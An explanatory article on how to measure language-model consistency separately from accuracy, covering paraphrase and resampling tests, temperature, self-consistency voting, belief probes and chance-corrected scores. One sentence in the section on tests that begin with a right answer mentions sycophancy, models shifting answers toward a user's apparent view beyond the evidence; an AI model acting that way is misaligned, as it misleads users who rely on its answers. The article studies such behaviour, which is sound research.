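# Measuring the consistency of language models without right answers

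## Consistency, accuracy and belief: what the words mean for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers questions the same way. Suppose a tester asks two models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. One model answers Sydney, and does so again when the tester rewords the question, asks it in French or includes it in a request for travel advice. The other answers Melbourne, then Perth, then Brisbane, then Melbourne again. A test that only counts right answers gives both models zero, but anyone who had to rely on them or repair them would want to know which one answers consistently.

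An answer key is the recorded right answers to a set of test questions; researchers also call it ground truth or gold labels. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the answer key. Consistency is how well a model's answers to related questions fit together, whether or not they are true. The Sydney model is consistent but inaccurate, and the erratic model is neither consistent nor accurate. A reader who had never heard of Australia could tell from the two transcripts which model is consistent.

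Real models differ in this way too. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave models each question of a four-option general-knowledge test ten times in identical words, and counted an answer as stable if the model picked the same letter at least nine times. Under one setting, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a small model from IBM's Granite family had almost the same average accuracy, 46.5% and 46.2%, but the DeepSeek model gave stable answers to 34% of the questions and the Granite model to only 11%. Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B, under a setting that leaves less to chance, gave stable answers to 98% of the questions. Its stable answer was wrong on 18% of all questions, and its overall error rate was about 20%, so nearly all its errors were stable, like the Sydney answer. The experiment didn't vary the wording, though, so some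 of these stable wrong answers might change if the questions were paraphrased.

### Four kinds of consistency

Questions can be related in several ways, and a model can fail on each of them separately:

- Same prompt, repeated: the tester sends "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gets Sydney seven times and Perth three times.
- Same question, reworded: "What is the capital of Australia?" gets Sydney, and "Name Australia's capital city" gets Melbourne.
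- Logically related questions: the model agrees that Sydney is the capital, and also agrees that it is false that Sydney is the capital.
- Same topic across a conversation: the model names Sydney in its first reply and, six replies later, mentions "the capital, Canberra".

Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, but it can mean giving the opposite answer when the question's logic changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. A model that says yes when asked whether cats are mammals should also say yes if the question is negated twice, and no if it is negated once. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of the families that had both. For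 the base question and its contrapositive, it did so in 72.4%. The contrapositive of "if it is raining, the ground is wet" is "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Gu and Chen give credit only for right answers, so these figures mix consistency with accuracy. Even so, a model can be consistent when a question's grammar changes but not when its logical form does.

Consistency is harder to judge in a conversation, because earlier turns legitimately change what a later question means. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) uses chains of questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, in which the first question sets the time period. After a question about Australia's government in 1995, "Who was the treasurer?" still refers to 1995, so naming the current treasurer is inconsistent with the conversation.

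This list of four is not standard. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers write a definition to suit their experiment, some use a very broad one and some give none, and the definitions sometimes contradict each other. The survey sorts them into a logical and an informal group. The logical group borrows rules from formal logic (a claim and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and two texts with the same meaning should get the same one). The informal group includes keeping the same moral values across situations.

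These conflicts affect how a model is judged. Research on automatic summaries often uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source document. If the Sydney model writes ten summaries of an article that names Canberra, and all ten say Sydney, it is perfectly consistent in the sense of repetition but inconsistent in the sense used in summarisation research. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of models that rate trustworthiness, defines consistency very narrowly, as identical responses to the same input under identical conditions. A model could meet that definition perfectly and still contradict itself whenever the input was reworded.

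### Varying the input and resampling the output

Novikova and colleagues also distinguish two ways of collecting answers. A tester can vary the input by writing several versions of a question and comparing the replies, or resample the output by sending one version many times.

A test that varies the wording of a question has to preserve its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write paraphrases, discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and kept only those that passed two checks of meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions had the same meaning. A small part of any measured inconsistency may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, although a stricter check left the conclusions unchanged. Across 13 models, rewording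 typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. That figure misses some conflicts because answers to factual questions were graded only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two different wrong answers, such as Sydney and Melbourne for the capital of Australia, get the same label, so a model that switches between them would appear consistent.

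An all-or-nothing consistency score also depends on the number of versions of each question, so it is hard to interpret unless that number is reported with it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with a single consistent answer falls steadily as the number of paraphrases grows from none to five, and interprets this as a sign of increasing confusion. But the share could not have risen, because once a model has given two different answers to a question, further paraphrases cannot undo the disagreement.

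Resampling depends on a setting called temperature. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The temperature T enters in the conversion:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature concentrates more of the probability on the most probable token and leaves less for the others. At T = 0, the program by convention always takes the most probable token. The table below shows an imaginary model with only three candidate answers. Its last column gives the expected agreement rate, which is the share of pairs of answers that are the same, whether right or wrong.

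| Temperature | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra | Expected agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |

The underlying scores are the same in every row. At temperature 0, this model is indistinguishable from one that puts all its probability on Sydney. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature makes a model produce tokens it would normally avoid, which can artificially inflate inconsistency.

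In practice, raising the temperature makes small models much less consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues found Llama-3-8B stable on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Its accuracy also fell, from 59% to 43%, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at 80.5% throughout. This difference fits the finding in *LLM4Trust* that lower temperatures make outputs more consistent but have no clear relation to accuracy.

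Even at temperature 0, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, the fraction of distinct outputs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was about 24% when the prompt was repeated exactly and 57% when it was reworded. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced new text. These figures count different wordings, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as distinct outputs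 even though they give the same answer.

Testers cannot choose the temperature for some current models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 or no setting, according to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran 38 models five times each on graduate economics problems, nominally at temperature 0, and checked which models applied the setting. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support it, and the gateway that relayed the requests dropped it without an error message. DeepSeek R1 accepts the setting but does not apply it. In pilot runs, R1 changed its final answer about one time in five.

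This matters for one of Akimitsu's results. When a problem contained an irrelevant passage, models without a reasoning mode (an extended stretch of working before the answer) tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied between answers. The two groups look like the Sydney model and the erratic model, but some of the variation may come from temperature, because several of the reasoning models were sampled at their own default temperature and the other models at 0.

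### "Self-consistency" as a way of choosing an answer

The term "self-consistency" most often refers to a decoding method, a procedure for getting an answer out of a model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program samples many chains of reasoning for one question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The answers must come from a fixed set, such as numbers or options, so that a program can count them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the term this way, with temperatures of about 0.7 to 1.0 to keep the chains varied.

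The method uses agreement among samples to pick an answer, and it is usually judged by accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that it works even for a model that is usually wrong, provided that the right answer keeps recurring and the wrong answers vary. If Canberra came up three times in ten and no other city came up more than twice, a vote over enough samples would return Canberra. But for the imaginary model in the table, at temperature 1, a vote over 40 samples would almost always return Sydney, and more samples would make that result even more likely.

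Novikova and colleagues use "self-consistency" in one place to mean that a model's explanations are stable across similar inputs, and in another to mean that its reasoning fits its final answer.

### Belief in a thin sense

For measurement, it is enough to define a belief thinly, as a state that leads a model to treat a claim as true across many contexts. If the Sydney model believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it would also say that a new ambassador should go to Sydney, place the federal parliament there and deny that Canberra is the capital. A model that had only absorbed a stock phrase from a bad quiz page would produce the phrase when prompted but answer the related questions correctly. Repetition alone cannot distinguish these two models, and formal accounts of stable belief require much more than repetition.

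Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that current methods can measure a model's beliefs. Asking the model is not enough, because training shapes what it says about its beliefs just as it shapes its other text. Watching what it does is not much better, because a language model only produces text, while people also reveal their beliefs by what they buy and where they go. A clever prompt does not solve the problem either, since everything in the prompt can influence the reply.

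The remaining option is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements from several subjects, using Meta's LLaMA 30b, and tested them on scientific facts outside the training set. The probes classified 81% to 83% of the plain statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37% to 41%, worse than chance. Adding those plain statements, along with negated examples from another subject, to the training set raised the score to only 53% to 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not reliably in new negated ones.

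They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no answer key. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. The probes' accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, and they had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained a negation.

The objection behind this result does not depend on the particular model. For any property P, the probability that a statement x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is 1:

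Pr(x ∧ P) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P) = 1

For example, a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" satisfies the sum condition as well as a probe that tracks truth. Coherence therefore rules out some candidates, but many remain.

None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann disagree with critics who hold that a system that only predicts the next token has no use for truth. They give the example of an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true may likewise be a good way to predict text, but it may not be, so they treat whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

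### Why measure consistency apart from accuracy

Many questions have no answer key that everyone would accept. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, whether people are morally responsible for their choices, and whether Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. A tester can't mark a model's answers to these questions right or wrong, but can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

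People who take advice from a model have their own reasons to care. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries a company whose chatbot answers identical questions from two customers differently may be guilty of deception or discrimination, and that doctors would distrust a system that read the same X-ray in contradictory ways. A user who asks once never sees the other answers that the model might have given. (Brainstorming is an obvious exception, where variety is the point.)

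A model may also not have a view to report. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sampled ten long answers to each question at temperature 0.9, inferred from each answer how the model ranked values, and correlated the rankings. The rankings agreed more closely on everyday moral dilemmas than on questions about subjects such as technology, crime and politics. Where they agree poorly, a report of what the model "thinks" about crime, based on one reply, describes only one of the many answers the model could have given.

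## Why scoring consistency against right answers mixes it with accuracy

When a test has an answer key, the easiest way to score consistency is to ask each question several times and calculate the share of questions that the model gets right every time. This share is called all-correct consistency here. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) defines consistency this way and scores eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 brainteasers that an adult should be able to answer in seconds. One type asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. (You drive, because the agency needs the car back.) Faghih and colleagues calculate the same share across paraphrases and call it "reliable capability".

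As a measure of consistency, this score has a fault that follows from two premises:

1. The score gives credit for a question only if every answer to it matches the answer key.
2. A stable belief can be false, so a model can keep giving an answer that doesn't match the key.

A consistency score that counts only right answers gives zero to a model that is never right, however stable its answers are. The score therefore can't distinguish a model with firm false beliefs from one that guesses badly.

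The first premise is the definition, and the second is an empirical claim. The stable wrong answers that Pinhanez and colleagues got from Llama-3.3-70B support the second. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also reports that 60% of wrong answers to financial questions had a consistency of at least 0.80, and 77.7% of those were identical in every variant of the question. A stable answer may not express a belief, but the argument applies equally well to answers alone.

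Suppose a tester gives three models 100 questions with four options each, and asks every question twice. Model A always picks the right option. Model B always picks the same wrong option for a given question. Model C picks one of the three wrong options at random each time.

| Model | Accuracy | All-correct consistency | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B: same wrong option both times | 0% | 0% | 100% |
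| C: random wrong option each time | 0% | 0% | about 33% |

Model C has a one-in-three chance of repeating its first answer to a question, so its two answers will usually match on between 24 and 42 of the questions. All-correct consistency puts B and C together at the bottom, even though B is as consistent as A in the ordinary sense of the word.

The fault also affects models that are sometimes right. Suppose two models answer 100 questions twice, and both get the same 60 right each time. On the other 40, one behaves like B and the other like C. Both have an all-correct consistency of 60%, but their agreement rates are 100% and about 73%. The score does fall when a model switches between a right answer and a wrong one, but it is the same whether a model repeats a wrong answer or switches to a different wrong one.

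OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 119 correct answers out of 300 on BrainBench, which works out at three runs for each of 100 questions, although Tang's description mentions ten runs. It answered 27 questions correctly every time, which accounts for 81 of the correct answers. The other 38 correct answers could cover at most 38 more questions, so GPT-4o must have got at least 35 questions wrong in every run. These all count as failures of consistency, even if it gave the same wrong answer each time.

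GPT-4o probably gave the same wrong answer every time on some of these questions. It was never right on the type of question that includes the rental car. In another of Tang's examples of this type, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the question is whether to walk or sail there. With only two options, a model that is wrong every time has almost certainly given the same answer every time. On a question like that, GPT-4o is a real example of Model B, with a consistency score of zero.

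Tang also subtracts consistency from accuracy and treats a large gap as a sign of unreliable reasoning. The gap was 6.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 16.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the gap is zero for Models A, B and C, so Model C, which changes its answer two times in three, would look as reliable as Model A.

### Tests that begin with a right answer

Some tests measure how often a model departs from an answer that was right at first. Faghih and colleagues take the questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording and calculate a flip rate, the share on which its majority result across paraphrases is no longer correct. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered about 400 of 1,040 original questions correctly and flipped on 11.3% of those. Some tests of sycophancy (shifting an answer further towards the user's apparent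 view than the evidence warrants) likewise count only how often a user talks the model out of a right answer.

Models B and C have no right answers that could change, so their flip rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The flip rate therefore can't distinguish them, even though one never changes its answer and the other changes it most of the time. Dividing all-correct consistency by accuracy, as Tang also does, has the same problem.

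An undefined rate can easily appear as a perfect score in a results table. Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got none of the 1,106 original SimpleQA questions right, and Faghih and colleagues list its flip rate as 0.0, the lowest of any model on that test. Yet on 9.1% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across paraphrases, as the model moved between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one. Qwen-3 0.6B should have had a dash instead, like the one in the table for a mathematics test, where a model got every original question right and so had no wrong answers to correct.

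A very small denominator is almost as bad. On SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B answered only five of 1,124 questions correctly (0.4%). It flipped on two of those five, which gives it a flip rate of 40% and makes it seem far worse than GPT-4.1, at 11.3%.

Even when the denominators are large, each model's flip rate covers a different set of questions, because it counts only the ones that model got right. A strong model's set will include hard questions that a weaker model's set leaves out because the weaker model got them wrong. Two flip rates can therefore differ because the questions differ, even if the models are equally consistent.

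### Counting agreement instead

The obvious fix is to ignore the answer key and count how often a model's answers are the same. Models A and B then score 100% and Model C scores about 33%, which is the ordering we want.

Answers can agree simply because they are all correct. Two strangers who know the capital of Australia will both say Canberra. Similarly, a model could work out the answers to two wordings of a question separately, and they would still match whenever both were correct.

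It is easy to calculate how much agreement this produces. Suppose a question has k options and each of two answers is right with probability p, independently of the other. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and if wrong answers fall evenly on the k−1 wrong options, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(k−1). So the expected agreement rate is:

p² + (1−p)²/(k−1)

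With four options, this gives:

| Accuracy p | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Expected agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.3% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two answers are equally unconnected in every row, but the agreement rate runs from 25% to 100%. A tester who saw 81% for one model and 33% for another might conclude that the first had much more settled views, when it only knew more. (The minimum is at p = 1/k, where the model is guessing among all the options. Model C has a slightly higher rate because it never picks the right option and so chooses among only three.)

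The formula is a special case of one in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how often two different models would agree by chance. The paper treats the wrong options as equally likely because a tester can reorder multiple-choice options, so "option B" in one question is unrelated to "option B" in the next. An older version in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition programs with people, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. By that version, two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) concludes that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

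The older version also counts any two wrong answers as agreeing, so it can't distinguish Model B from Model C either. Measuring agreement requires comparing the answers themselves, because comparing only whether they are right can hide a lot of inconsistency. On the mathematics test MATH-500, Faghih and colleagues calculated that the chance of LLaMA-3 8B giving different results for two paraphrases of a question was 0.11 when they compared only right and wrong, and 0.45 when they compared the answers. For GPT-4.1, which makes few mistakes, the two figures were 0.03 and 0.05.

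The formula describes an idealised model, and real models depart from it in at least two ways. First, questions differ in difficulty. A model that always answers half of the questions correctly and picks a random wrong option on the rest has an accuracy of 50%, for which the formula gives an agreement rate of 33%. Its actual agreement rate is 67%, because its answers always match on the first half and match a third of the time on the second. The average of p² over a set of questions equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p, so variation in p adds agreement. In this example, about three-quarters of the extra agreement comes from right answers, so they can produce even more agreement than the formula suggests.

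The other departure is that wrong answers aren't spread evenly across the options. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) examined cases in which a model's most common answer was wrong. Its estimates imply that, in a typical case, this answer made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the wrong answers. Two wrong answers will then match at least 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they were spread evenly over three options. Agreement higher than the formula predicts may therefore mean only that the model favors one wrong option.

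Agreement can also be high when a model knows almost nothing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports results for 34 models on paraphrased four-option questions from six benchmarks. Six of the models had an average accuracy of 24%, and their scores on each benchmark were within a percentage point of one another. Six unrelated models are unlikely to know the same amount about everything. It is much more likely that each of them always picked the same option number. The researchers kept the options in their original order when they reworded a question, so such a model would agree with itself every time, while the formula predicts about 25% agreement.

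Agreement differs from accuracy, but it can't be interpreted without it. An 81% agreement rate is what independent answers would give at 90% accuracy, and far more than they would give at 50%. All-correct consistency also can't be interpreted without accuracy, and *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) proposes a correction that compares a model's score with the scores possible at its accuracy.

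### Consistent right answers and consistent wrong ones

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue in *From Form(s) to Meaning* that a repeated mistake may be more informative than a repeated right answer, because two right answers can agree without any connection between them. With this in mind, they tested whether GPT-3.5 understands a question independently of its wording or handles each wording separately.

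They first had GPT-3.5 answer a set of questions in English. Then they had the same model paraphrase the questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and answer the new versions. Because the model wrote the new versions itself, it should treat each one as equivalent to the original. They counted two answers as consistent if both meant the same thing, whether or not they were correct.

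Some questions asked for simple facts: the headquarters of 500 companies, the birth years of 930 writers, and the medallists in Olympic downhill skiing. Others came from existing benchmarks. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In COPA, it must choose which of two alternatives is more plausibly connected to a statement. As a baseline, the researchers also asked the same English questions twice at a temperature of 0.2. The table gives English accuracy, followed by the consistency of the first English answers with each of the other sets.

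| Task | English accuracy | Same English question | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Writers' birth years | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| Olympic downhill | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| XNLI | 43.7% | 96.0% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 82.8% |
| COPA | 84.4% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 88.8% | 86.0% |

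Consistency was lower across wordings and languages than between two runs of the same question, so randomness in sampling explains only part of the inconsistency. Bad translations don't seem to explain much of it either. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct, and keeping only the best translations of the benchmark questions changed consistency by less than three percentage points.

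Ohmer and colleagues then split the results by whether the English answer was right, and GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when it was. They take this as a sign that the model gave some consistent right answers because it had learned the same fact twice, for example once from English text and once from German text. A consistent wrong answer is harder to explain this way, since the English and German texts would both have to contain the same error. Consistent mistakes are therefore stronger evidence that both answers come from one underlying view.

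The formula above shows how much stronger the evidence for a single stored view is when the matching answers are wrong. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on four-option questions and answers two wordings of each. If it has a single stored view of each question, its two answers always match. If it instead works out each answer separately, a right first answer is matched by the second with probability 0.9, so a match favours the single view by a factor of only 1.1. When the first answer is wrong, that probability falls to about 0.03, and a match favours the single view by a factor of 30. All-correct scoring gives no credit for matching wrong answers.

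The factor of 30 depends on wrong answers being evenly spread, but some mistakes are more common than others. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they have presumably written so in several languages. A model could learn that error separately in two languages, just as easily as it could learn the truth separately in both. So a rare mistake that appears in two languages is better evidence than a common one.

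By the same calculation, right answers would be more consistent than wrong ones even if the model answered each wording independently. At 90% accuracy, a second answer would match a right first answer 90% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time. The difference in GPT-3.5's consistency fits the idea that it handles each wording separately, but doesn't prove that it handles all of them that way.

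The published scores imply that GPT-3.5 repeated many of its mistakes. On the downhill questions, its English and German answers matched 76.9% of the time, but its German answers were right only 35.0% of the time. Even if all the right German answers had matching English ones, at least 41.9% of the questions must have received the same wrong name in both languages. The questions had no list of options, so chance can't explain these matches. A habit shared by both languages, such as naming a famous skier of the period, might explain them. In the paraphrase experiment, the wrong names were usually those of people who had won other medals in the same event or had won other competitions. All-correct consistency for English and German could not have been higher than the German accuracy of 35.0%, which is less than half the agreement rate.

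### Would easier questions help?

Another option is to keep the all-correct score but use only questions the model surely knows how to answer. Any wrong answer would then be a lapse in consistency rather than a gap in knowledge.

If the model answers every question correctly on every wording, though, the test can't measure consistency separately from accuracy, because two answers that both match the key must match each other. Accuracy slightly below 100% also limits how much agreement can vary. If a model's accuracy is a on one wording and b on another, and each question has one right answer, the agreement rate can't be lower than a + b − 1 or higher than 1 − |a − b|. A model that is 99% accurate on both wordings must give matching answers at least 98% of the time. At 60% on both, the agreement rate could be anything from 20% to 100%.

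Ohmer and colleagues found this problem in two of their simplest tasks and left both out of their main consistency results. When they asked GPT-3.5 for the atomic number of a chemical element, it was right every time in English and almost every time in the other languages, so its consistency was 98.9% or higher. When they asked it to add two numbers written out in words, it was right 99.4% of the time in English, 45.2% in German and 19.2% in Swedish. Its English answers agreed with the German ones 45.0% of the time and with the Swedish ones 19.4% of the time. Because the English answers were almost all right, their agreement with the answers in another language nearly equalled the accuracy in that language. The addition task also shows that questions that are easy in one wording can be hard in another, so a tester who wanted to use only questions the model almost always gets right would have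 to check every version first.

All eight models got ten of the BrainBench questions right in every run, so those questions couldn't separate the models on consistency or accuracy. On three other questions, every model was wrong in every run. These might have been very informative about consistency, because a model could have repeated one mistake or made a different one each time, but the all-correct score is zero in either case.

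Easy questions also miss the cases that matter most here, which are stable false beliefs. To find them, a tester has to ask about things the model gets wrong. In 52 of the 61 cases in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) where a model behaved consistently on a hard task, the scorer marked its answer wrong. If the questions are very hard, a model may have no view and simply guess, but a tester can detect this from its agreement rate unless it always guesses the same option.

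### What all-correct consistency is good for

The all-correct score is still useful because it shows how many questions a user can rely on the model to get right every time. For a hospital or a tax office, a model that repeats the same wrong answer is no better than one that gives different wrong answers, and may be worse. The score measures dependable performance, so Faghih and colleagues' term "reliable capability" describes it better than "consistency" does.

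It can also change which model a user should prefer. On BrainBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4, by 74.3% to 70.7%, but GPT-5.4 answered 63 questions correctly every time, compared with 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That five-question difference is small and might disappear in a larger test. Still, accuracy is the better measure for someone who will ask each question once, while the number of questions answered correctly every time is better for someone who needs to give every customer the same right answer.

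The score is also useful for screening out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) works out how likely a guesser is to pass a test that repeats each question. If a model guesses with probability r of being right each time, its chance of being right at least m times out of M is:

P = Σⱼ C(M, j) rʲ (1−r)ᴹ⁻ʲ, summing from j = m to M

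Here C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the M answers are right. With five options, a model that guesses at random gets a question right 20% of the time on a single attempt. Its chance of being right at least six times out of ten is 0.6%, and its chance of being right all ten times is about one in ten million.

This works only if the model makes a fresh guess each time. A model that runs at temperature 0, or that always picks the second option, will usually repeat a correct guess on every repetition, so the guess will look like knowledge. Shuffling the options between repetitions removes the advantage of always picking the same position, but it doesn't help if the model favors the wording of an option that happens to be right.

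## Correcting consistency scores for accuracy and chance

All-correct consistency and the agreement rate both depend on accuracy, so a tester comparing two models has to work out how much of each score is due to accuracy. One way is to compare each model with an imaginary one that is equally accurate but whose answers to related questions are independent of each other. If the real model scores higher, the difference may be due to consistency. These corrections still need an answer key. They give sensible results for models of middling accuracy, but most fail for a model that is always wrong.

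### Relative consistency

In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović propose a correction for all-correct consistency. They use pairs of questions that differ in one small detail, which often changes the right answer. One pair asks which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and then which has fewer. A model that answers "Marsilea" both times gets one of the two right.

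Suppose a test has n pairs of questions and a model gets a of the 2n questions right. Let c be the number of pairs in which both answers are right. Each of these pairs contains two right answers, so c is at most a/2. The 2n − a wrong answers fall in at most 2n − a pairs, so c is at least a − n, and it can't be negative.

Some values of c within this range are much more likely than others. If the right answers fall on questions at random, the probability of getting exactly c pairs fully right is:

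P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n−c, a−2c) × 2ᵃ⁻²ᶜ / C(2n, a)

C(2n, a) is the number of ways to choose which a of the 2n questions are answered correctly. C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose the pairs with two right answers, and C(n−c, a−2c) is the number of ways to choose the pairs with one. Either answer in each of those a−2c pairs could be the right one, which gives the factor 2ᵃ⁻²ᶜ. Relative consistency is the sum of P(c) over all possible values of c up to and including the model's own.

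There are six ways to place two right answers among the four answers in two pairs. Both fall in the same pair in two of these, so c = 1 has probability 1/3. They fall in different pairs in the other four, so c = 0 has probability 2/3. A model with c = 0 therefore has a relative consistency of 67%, and a model with c = 1 has 100%. Since 67% is the lowest possible value here, relative consistency is not very informative on such a small test.

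Relative consistency is more informative with 100 pairs. Johnson and Marasović compare a model that has 65% accuracy and 45% all-correct consistency with one that has 75% and 55%. The second model scores higher on both measures, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first. If right answers were placed randomly, about 42 pairs would be fully right at 65% accuracy and about 56 at 75%. The first model's 45 is above that baseline, and the second model's 55 is slightly below it. Johnson and Marasović would still recommend the second model to a user. They think relative consistency is more useful for comparing training methods, to find which one gives a model a stronger tendency to get both halves of a pair right.

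They also used it to reinterpret earlier results, including four from Gardner and colleagues (2020). The "expected" column below shows what the all-correct consistency would be, on average, if the right answers were placed at random.

| Task | Pairs | Accuracy | All-correct consistency | Expected | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.5% | about 0% |
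| Predicting the stance of a text | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |
| Reasoning about effects in a passage | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| Common sense about time | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The parser and the model that reasons about effects have almost the same all-correct consistency, but the parser is far below its baseline and the other model is slightly above its own. The parser's figures imply that it got exactly one answer right in roughly 114 of the 150 pairs. It may often have missed the detail that changed and given the same analysis twice, like the model that always answers "Marsilea", which would explain its low relative consistency.

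### What a high relative consistency means

Like a significance test, relative consistency measures how confident we can be that a model beats its baseline, but not the size of the difference. It also depends heavily on the number of pairs. If the two models above had the same percentages on 1,000 pairs, their relative consistencies would be over 99.9% and about 2%.

Relative consistency can reach its maximum on a large test. Johnson and Marasović examined a reading model that Dua and colleagues (2021) had trained in three ways and tested on 844 pairs. The best method raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and all-correct consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100.0% for all three methods, which Johnson and Marasović took as a sign that consistency had improved in the right way. But the margin of all-correct consistency over the baseline shrank from about 9 percentage points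 to 6, so all-correct consistency rose mainly because the model became more accurate.

On smaller tests, a few answers can change relative consistency a lot. Two versions of another model had the same all-correct consistency, 42.86%, but relative consistencies of 17.1% and 30.4%. The published percentages fit a test of 196 pairs. If the test was that size, the version with the higher relative consistency got only two fewer of the 392 questions right.

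### Correcting for the format of the test

Another approach, chance correction, rescales agreement directly:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the model's agreement with itself minus the baseline, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement minus the baseline. A score of 0 means the agreement equals the baseline, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means agreement below the baseline. The score depends on how the tester chooses the baseline.

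In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) base the agreement expected by chance on the format of the test. They had ten models write text to meet a requirement and then judge, in a separate prompt, whether the text met it. For example, a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and is later asked whether the reasoning is incomplete. Ten of the 12 tests end in a yes-or-no judgement, so the expected agreement is 1/2. In the other two, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question to make a particular option correct and then answers it, so the expected agreement is 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the number of options.

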